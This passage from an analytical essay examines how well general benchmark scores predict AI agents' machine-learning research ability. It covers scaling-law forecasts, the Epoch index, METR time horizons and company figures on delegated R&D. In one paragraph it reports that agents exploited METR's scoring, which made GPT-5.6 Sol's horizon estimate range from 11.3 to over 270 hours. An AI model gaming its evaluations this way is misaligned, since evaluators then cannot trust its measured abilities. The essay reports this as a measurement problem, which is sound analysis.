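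The defence therefore works fairly well for CORE-Bench, the benchmark here closest to machine learning research. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench and 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web. The CORE-Bench estimate also covers models of very different strength, so it can be high even though four Claude models changed order under Claude Code.

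Another option is to compare each model's best score across scaffolds. On DeltaML-Bench, this puts GPT-5 ahead on both schedules, as GPQA scores predict. Using best scores on PaperBench also brought its ranking much closer to GPQA's. General benchmark scores may better predict what a model can do with good elicitation than what it does in an arbitrary scaffold, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two small comparisons.

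### Equal preparation before the test

Training can distort comparisons between models, much as scaffolds can. Developers often include material resembling popular benchmarks in a model's training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that this can explain why one family of models seems better than another, and proposes fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before testing.

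Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 openly available models on 24 benchmarks, both as released and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The benchmarks cover reading, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. Most are multiple-choice, and none is agentic.

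Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance in scores also rose, from 70% to 86%.

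Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that this agreement is not an artifact of fine-tuning, which could, for instance, have made the models more alike. They ranked base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the models' benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). For models trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

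The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes agreement more likely. The first principal component also rose with the compute used in the original training. After equal preparation, larger and more heavily trained models would tend to score higher on most tests, but two frontier models of similar size might still rank in a different order from one test to another.

Unequal preparation could also weaken the correlation between general benchmarks and research evaluations. Suppose each score is the sum of a common ability with a variance of 1 and test-specific preparation with a variance of 0.5, and that the two kinds of preparation are unrelated. The correlation between the tests is then 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Equalising preparation for the general benchmark alone raises it to 1 / √1.5 = 0.82, and equalising it for both raises it to 1. A low correlation between GPQA and a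 research evaluation therefore doesn't prove that research needs a separate ability, because the models may have had different amounts of practice.

For someone choosing between models as they are sold, though, practice also matters. A model that has been trained heavily to work as an agent may really be the better researcher, even if a rival could catch up with the same training. Giving both models the same training before testing them would hide that advantage.

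Developers also have an incentive to prepare their models for whatever test people use. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own. If all models are tuned equally before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

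Applying the method to research evaluations would be difficult. It requires fine-tuning the models, which many commercial developers don't allow. It also requires a supply of training tasks, and PaperBench has only 20 papers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a separate training set by using reinforcement learning at test time, which made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more consistent. But reinforcement learning requires many attempts per task, and this takes far more compute when one attempt runs for twelve hours on a graphics processor than when the task is a school mathematics problem.

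## Forecasting future agents from the scores of existing models

Forecasters have to assume that future models will follow a relation fitted to existing ones. Researchers have mostly tested such relations on short questions and on agents doing work other than machine learning research. Only one of the studies below forecasts results on a research evaluation, METR's RE-Bench.

### Observational scaling

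Developers often forecast with scaling laws. They train several sizes of a model in the same way, fit a trend relating performance to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and extend it to larger models. This works poorly across developers, because some get much better performance from the same compute. Microsoft's Phi-2 used about a quarter of the compute of Meta's Llama 2 7B but scored 58% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 44%.

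Those figures come from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, who avoid the problem by putting general ability between compute and the target. Their method, observational scaling, has three relations. For a model *m* from family *f*, in terms of scores rather than error rates, they are:

- General scores: *B*ᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · *S*ₘ
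- Compute: *S*ₘ ≈ θ_f log *C*ₘ + ν_f
- Target score: *Y*ₘ ≈ *h* σ(β · *S*ₘ + α)

*B*ᵢₘ is the model's score on general benchmark *i*, and *C*ₘ is its training compute. *S*ₘ is a short list of numbers summarising the model's abilities. σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1, and *h* is the highest score the curve can reach.

Ruan and colleagues found *S* by running a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the three components as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

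The family appears only in the compute relation, through θ and ν, which describe how efficiently that developer turns compute into ability. Once *S* is known, the forecast doesn't depend on who made the model or how. The method can therefore be used for models such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI hasn't published. But it also predicts the same agent score for any two models with the same abilities on short questions, and the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found suggests that this isn't quite right.

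### GPT-4 as the test case

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. For each collection, they held back the top 10% of models, fitted the curve to the rest, and used the held-back models' scores on general benchmarks to predict their agent scores. The predictions were close, even though the held-back models scored much higher than those used for the fit.

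This amounts to three predictions for two models, because the top 10% contained GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench but only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval, which measures programming ability, had the most weight in both fits. MMLU also mattered on AgentBench, and GSM8K on AgentBoard. The result therefore supports using a mixture of short tests that includes coding, but doesn't show that knowledge or science questions alone would have been enough.

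GPT-4's general scores were also known, so the experiment tested only the step from general ability to agent performance. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves, and they later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves held up well, but they were checked on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words rather than agent tasks. These models' general scores were also measured before the curves were used to predict their task performance.

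The agent result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the agents in both collections used simple scaffolds and models that didn't reason at length. Ruan and colleagues left fine-tuning and heavier computation at inference to future work. Developers have since trained models specifically for long tasks with tools, and leading models now score near the maximum on MMLU and similar tests. An analyst forecasting today's agents would need new general benchmarks and a new fit.

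Fitting the curve to a research evaluation would also be expensive. On a set of mathematics tasks, Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same predictions from 12 well-chosen models as from 47. Running 12 models once each on PaperBench at o1's prices would cost about $110,000. Several of those models would have to be weak to cover a wide range of ability, and if the weak models all scored near zero, their results would be little help in estimating how steeply scores rise as ability increases.

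### How two good fits can disagree

Suppose a single number measures capability, the highest possible score is 100%, and the intercept α is −2. The table shows the scores for two slopes, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Capability | Slope 0.8 (%) | Slope 1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 31 |
| 3 | 60 | 83 |

For the strongest model, with a capability of 3, a slope of 0.8 gives σ(−2 + 0.8 × 3) = σ(0.4), or 60%, while a slope of 1.2 gives σ(1.6), or 83%. If no existing model has a capability above 1, the two curves differ by at most 8 points for existing models. On a test with 45 tasks, like CORE-Bench, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a handful of models couldn't show which slope is right.

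The predicted score also depends on the maximum. With a slope of 1.2 and a maximum of 80%, a model with a capability of 1 would score 25%, almost the same as with the slope of 0.8 and a maximum of 100%. A model with a capability of 3 would score 67%.

Recent RE-Bench results show the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates from METR's logs, with each run marked as a pass or a fail. The success rates, with developer-reported GPQA Diamond scores in parentheses, are less than 40% for GPT-5 (about 86%), 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (83.4%), 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 (87.0%) and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 (91.3%).

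An S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, using GPQA as the measure of capability, predicts that Opus 4.6 will score 79% on RE-Bench. A curve fitted to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predicts 97% or more. The second forecast was right, but a forecaster with only the earlier scores would have had no reason to prefer it. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and these two-model fits are cruder than any a forecaster would publish. Still, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 differ by about one point on GPQA and by more than 20 on RE-Bench, and a gap that large can greatly change any fit to a few models.

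### From release date to agent score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of future models from release date or training compute, which they can know in advance. Two of their six methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from one of these inputs to the benchmark score. The other four fit a straight line from one of these inputs to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

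They tested the methods on 38 open models and six benchmarks of short questions and instructions, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The errors below are root mean squared errors, an average that gives large misses extra weight, and cover only models that were the best of their time.

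| Intermediate measure | Error from release date (points) | Error from compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

To forecast agents' scores, Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date and then the scores from Elo, although using the principal component instead of Elo did slightly better. Nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component. They couldn't use compute because developers had mostly stopped publishing it.

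They then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, using a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models. A second set of forecasts, for high elicitation, added the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because they had no suitable data.

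### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were made in February 2025 for January 2026. The outcomes below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also gives the median prediction of 421 survey respondents.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, high elicitation | Survey median | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
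| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high. The forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* was also too high. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

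Faulty tests may explain part of why the forecast missed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tests had kept scores to about 80%, since estimates of the error rate ranged from 5 to 10%. But OpenAI later audited 138 difficult problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so an agent would have to pass some of the faulty tests to reach 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026, but a score that high would now be hard to interpret.

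The forecast for a simple scaffold is harder to check, because the best reported scores usually come from elaborate ones. *AI in 2025*, a review from the research organisation FAR.AI, puts both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at 74% on SWE-bench but doesn't name the scaffold. If the scaffold was simple, the forecast was about 20 points too low.

Cybench scores rose faster than either the curve or the survey predicted, beating the high-elicitation forecast by 16 points.

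The RE-Bench forecast, which matters most here, was also too low, though the comparison isn't exact. The score of 1.13 is for Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. The two sets of scores also may not be directly comparable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.61 in Epoch AI's data but 0.51 in the data used for the forecast. Subtracting that 0.10 difference would still leave Gemini 3 Pro at 1.03, well above 0.73. METR had also put little effort into elicitation when it collected the earlier scores, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low for this reason.

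RE-Bench scores were forecast to reach 1, the level of the expert reference solutions, around December 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, they reached it about a year earlier, which is still within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is justified when the forecast rests on only eight models, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

The survey's median for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, and its medians for the other two benchmarks were close to the high-elicitation forecasts. The comparison is unfair because the survey quoted a higher starting score for RE-Bench and most participants answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger model. Participants also disagreed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of its own staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on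 RE-Bench because they expected faster progress. Still, the result provides no evidence that fitting a curve through general ability gives better forecasts than informed judgement.

### How much the general score adds

Even with the Elo step, the forecast depends only on the release date. If Elo = *c* × date + *d*, and the agent score is σ(*e* × Elo + *f*), then substituting the first into the second gives

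agent score = σ(*ec* × date + *ed* + *f*).

This is the same S-shaped curve in release date that the direct method fits. The Elo step changes only how the analyst estimates the slope and intercept. That can still help, because many more models have Elo ratings than scores on expensive agent tests.

In the backtest, adding Elo reduced the error from 12.5 to 9.5 points, and adding the principal component reduced it to 8.2. These gains are useful, but the targets were short tests, each group had few leading models, and some groups covered only about two months. Pimpale and colleagues didn't run the same backtest on agents.

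The rank correlations below, calculated from their published data, give a rough check of how well Elo and release date predict the ranking of the models they tested as agents.

| Agent scores | Models | With Elo | With release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 8 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same models | 8 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all models with a rating | 14 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

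Among the eight models with RE-Bench scores, Elo predicts performance no better than release date does. It is the better predictor on SWE-bench only when the comparison includes six more models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a recent but small model that solved about 1% of the problems. General ability helps to tell strong models from weak ones of the same age, but a forecast of the best agent at a future date doesn't need that because it leaves out the weak models. With eight models, though, the interval around 0.69 runs from about zero to 0.94, so Elo could be considerably more or less useful than this comparison suggests.

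Elo is also an indirect measure of performance on tests such as GPQA, since it is based on which answers people prefer. Across the models in the backtest, its correlation with the principal component of benchmark scores was 0.86.

A general score should predict better once a model exists and someone has measured it. Pimpale and colleagues also tested this case, using all the models rather than just the leading ones. Predicting a benchmark from a model's actual principal component, the general score, gave an error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 from its Elo rating, 10.2 from compute and 14.6 from release date. The general score therefore gave less than half the error of release date alone, though again only for predicting one short test from another.

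### What a training budget can buy

Forecasters who know how much compute a developer will have might use that instead of the release date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,400 more models themselves, on the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues.

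Models with the same compute can differ widely because developers train them further in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the attainable score is

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* σ(*a* + *bz*),

where *y*₀ is the floor and *y*₀ + *L* the ceiling. They choose the four numbers so that about 98% of models fall below the curve. For 10²⁴ operations, it gives 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

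To test whether the curve changes over time, they divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. That margin is large because only 2% of models should be above the curve, so an error of two points could mean that twice as many were. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

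The check also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it did not test whether the curve extends to larger training runs, as a forecast of stronger agents requires. A longer check is more encouraging, because curves fitted to the older models mostly remained above the best scores of the additional models, the latest of which came out in March 2026.

Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains came from training models of the same size for longer. But attainable MATH scores also rose for models trained with the same amount of compute, mostly when that amount was large.

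None of the six benchmarks is agentic, so the study doesn't show how stable the curve for a research evaluation would be. When it compared models before and after further training, models fresh from pre-training were already close to the attainable score on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Research agents have to reason and follow instructions at every step, so their scores probably also depend heavily on later training. If so, a curve based on pre-training compute would go out of date quickly.

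### Reasoning models and inference compute

The largest known break of this kind came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more inference compute, the computation done when a model is in use. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, when the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising by 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Extending the slower trend for two years would have given a forecast gain of 12 points, compared with 28 at the faster rate.

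The step from o1-mini to o1, three months apart, was about 6 points, as much as a year of progress at the slower rate.

A break like this can change how fast general ability rises, which makes any forecast that starts from a date inaccurate. An analyst can correct for that by measuring the new models' general scores. The break can also change the relation between general ability and agent performance, and then even a forecast that starts from a measured general score will be wrong.

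The earlier curve, with a slope of 0.8, predicts a score of 60% for a model with a capability of 3. The model could score lower or higher than this with the same general score. If one of those three units came from reasoning that helps on exam questions but not on long tasks, the model would score σ(−2 + 0.8 × 2), or 40%. If its developer had instead trained it heavily to work as an agent, enough to raise the intercept by 1, it would score 80%.

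Some evidence indicates that the relation did change. In the data from Pimpale and colleagues, o1-mini had a higher Elo rating than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1306 to 1284) but solved 18% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with Claude's 33%. o3-mini's low PaperBench score fits this pattern. These cases suggest that early reasoning models were worse agents than their general scores would predict. Pimpale and colleagues had data for only two reasoning models, so their curve mostly describes older, non-reasoning models. They expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too low, and the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low.

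Trends over time also don't support a fixed relation between general ability and performance on long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If the logarithm of the time horizon were a linear function of the index, both would have accelerated by the same percentage at the same time. The difference may be noise, since the two measures cover different models and the dates of the accelerations are uncertain.

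Inference compute also makes it unclear which general score to use. A model's score depends on how long it may think, and the point at which more time stops helping differs between tests. After a few minutes of reasoning, there is little left to do on a GPQA question, while an agent with 12 hours can keep running experiments. Extra time barely helped o1 on PaperBench, so it mattered little that its GPQA score doesn't measure how well it uses long runs. But a model that makes better use of them could become a much better researcher without any change in its GPQA score.

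### Forecasts made in 2026

Most forecasts published in 2026 predict measures other than research evaluations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that began in April, asked how long a software task AI systems would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These forecasts are judgements, and METR's tasks are broader than machine learning research.

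Expert forecasts can also be far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed, though later sets may be harder.

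*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, comes closest to forecasting research ability from general scores. It estimates how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The gain over working without AI therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. The correction assumes that coding speed-up follows the index.

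## Benchmark gains compared with actual research work

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research they hand to their models. They offer a rough check on the assumption that research speeds up as a general index rises. General scores rose steadily during 2026, but the share of research work that Anthropic says Claude "leads" went from under 1% to 26% in six months.

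### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI notes that leading models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking 41 benchmarks through models with scores on more than one of them. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to infer how hard each benchmark is, and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones.

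Epoch AI assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters use for agent scores. Epoch AI estimates these values together from all the scores it has.

Suppose models X and Y have taken no benchmark in common. X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and Y scores 50% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder, and Y is two units more capable than X even though their scores are equal.

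Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives Epoch's published values for four of OpenAI's leading models.

| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

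From o1 to Astra, the average rise was 14 points a year, the same as the trend for the best models overall since September 2024. These released models show no sudden jump in 2026. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.)

The index also gives different values to models released at the same time. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day as GPT-5, but Epoch AI lists them at about 142 and 139 in the settings it tested. However, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value while being very capable in its own field. This might apply to a model trained mainly for machine learning research.

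### Task length as an intermediate measure

METR's time horizon falls between a general benchmark and a research evaluation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it using the times skilled people took on RE-Bench, on a larger set of software tasks called HCAST, and on 66 shorter tasks. These tasks include some machine learning research and a lot of ordinary programming and cybersecurity.

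For each model, METR runs every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Neither measures how long an agent can keep working. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

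The time-horizon measure became much less precise as models improved. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times, and the rest relied on estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

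Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more than the shortage of long tasks. METR looks for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring, and reviewers decide how to re-score them. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. That 24-fold range is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

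*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

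These results allow a rough test of the link between task length and the Epoch index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours. Astra scores 17 points higher on the index, or 3.4 doublings, so its predicted horizon is about 32 hours. This is quite close to a working week of around 40 hours, although METR changed its tasks in between.

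But release dates predict the time horizon nearly as well as the index does. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, and if the horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached about 29 hours by then.

### Research work handed to models

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much R&D work is delegated to AI rather than how well AI does on tests. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or AL4, including 26% at AL4, and none was at AL5.

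Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. A rater that always gave Claude too much credit would inflate both the February and August figures, so that bias alone couldn't easily produce the whole rise. A change in how staff describe their work would be harder to detect. If they started writing "Claude did this" instead of "I did this with Claude", the recorded level could rise with no change in the work.

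OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may finish a task much faster than a person, or spend hours on something that nobody ends up using.

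OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of tasks of that length, for example, they did so unaided on less than 30%.

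OpenAI sorted agents' output into categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, especially in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

### Steady ability, sudden delegation

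A steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise in delegated work if much of the work becomes feasible at about the same time. Suppose that a model needs a certain index value to lead each piece of a company's research, and that these required values follow a bell curve. A model that can lead 1% of the work has an index value 2.33 standard deviations below the average requirement, and one that can lead 26% is 0.64 below. Going from 1% to 26% therefore takes a rise of about 1.7 standard deviations.

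If the index rose by 7 points in those six months, one standard deviation is about 4 points, and another 7 points would take the share from 26% to 85%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that the work is surprisingly uniform in difficulty. About 95% of it would have to fall within a range of 17 points, which is little more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. Fixing a broken script and deciding what the company should study next are both part of research, and they probably differ by more than 17 points.

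Gains in general ability are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in Anthropic's figure, unless its internal models improved much faster than public ones. Better tools and growing trust in the agents could explain some of the rise.

How people decide when to delegate can also make the change more abrupt. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes three. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the task anyway. Delegating then saves time on average only if the agent's success rate is above 75%, so an improvement from 70% to 80% could lead researchers to delegate all such tasks.

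Even the contrast between "steady" and "sudden" depends partly on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that represent equal amounts of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A rise of 14 points a year is a straight line on the Epoch index, but by the conversion above, the same progress multiplies the time horizon by seven each year. Both measures put the models in the same order, but neither can show whether the underlying ability is accelerating.

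### Success rates on companies' own tasks

OpenAI's data can also be compared more directly with METR's time horizon. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and OpenAI grouped the requests by how long they would have taken a person. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart as showing a roughly flat 80% time horizon.

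These readings don't necessarily conflict, because success on long tasks can improve without moving the point where the curve crosses 80%. The invented figures below show two curves with the same 80% horizon.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% time horizon | 74 minutes | 6.1 hours |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 17% | 47% |

The July agents would be far more useful for long tasks, especially with someone available to correct them, but an analyst who looked only at the 80% horizon would see no progress.

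Newer data show some growth in the 80% horizon, but much less than benchmark trends imply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate from the Epoch index is about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. That gap is five doublings, or about 25 index points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Astra.

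Part of the gap arises because the agents are compared with different groups of people. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers already know their code and projects. Naam cites an estimate that such experts could be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold adjustment would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam had already raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

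METR's tasks are also cleaner than most research, with complete instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

As agents improve, researchers also give them longer and harder tasks, which OpenAI says its staff have done. Success rates could then stay level even if the agents would do much better on January's tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's fixed suite avoids the problem but resembles actual research less closely. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that the Epoch index poorly estimates success on companies' own tasks. It is much weaker evidence that agents have stopped improving, and it doesn't show whether the index ranks models correctly.

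### Results that other researchers would accept

An agent can finish a task without producing a result that anyone wants to use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

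Two cases show that an agent can do the engineering for a research project and still fail to produce acceptable research, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. If authors would accept half of such results, two rejections in a row would happen 25% of the time. Even at a 75% acceptance rate, they would happen about 6% of the time. The original authors may also be unusually demanding judges, since they know the problem well and have their own idea of what a good answer looks like. The study compared two models on a single paper, so it can't show whether general scores rank models correctly on this kind of work.

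METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models had kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, the kind most general benchmarks use. Developers can train models directly on such answers, so models may improve faster at these tasks than at choosing a research direction.

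Another METR experiment used a real public project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the recent records. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress once METR had ruled out random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

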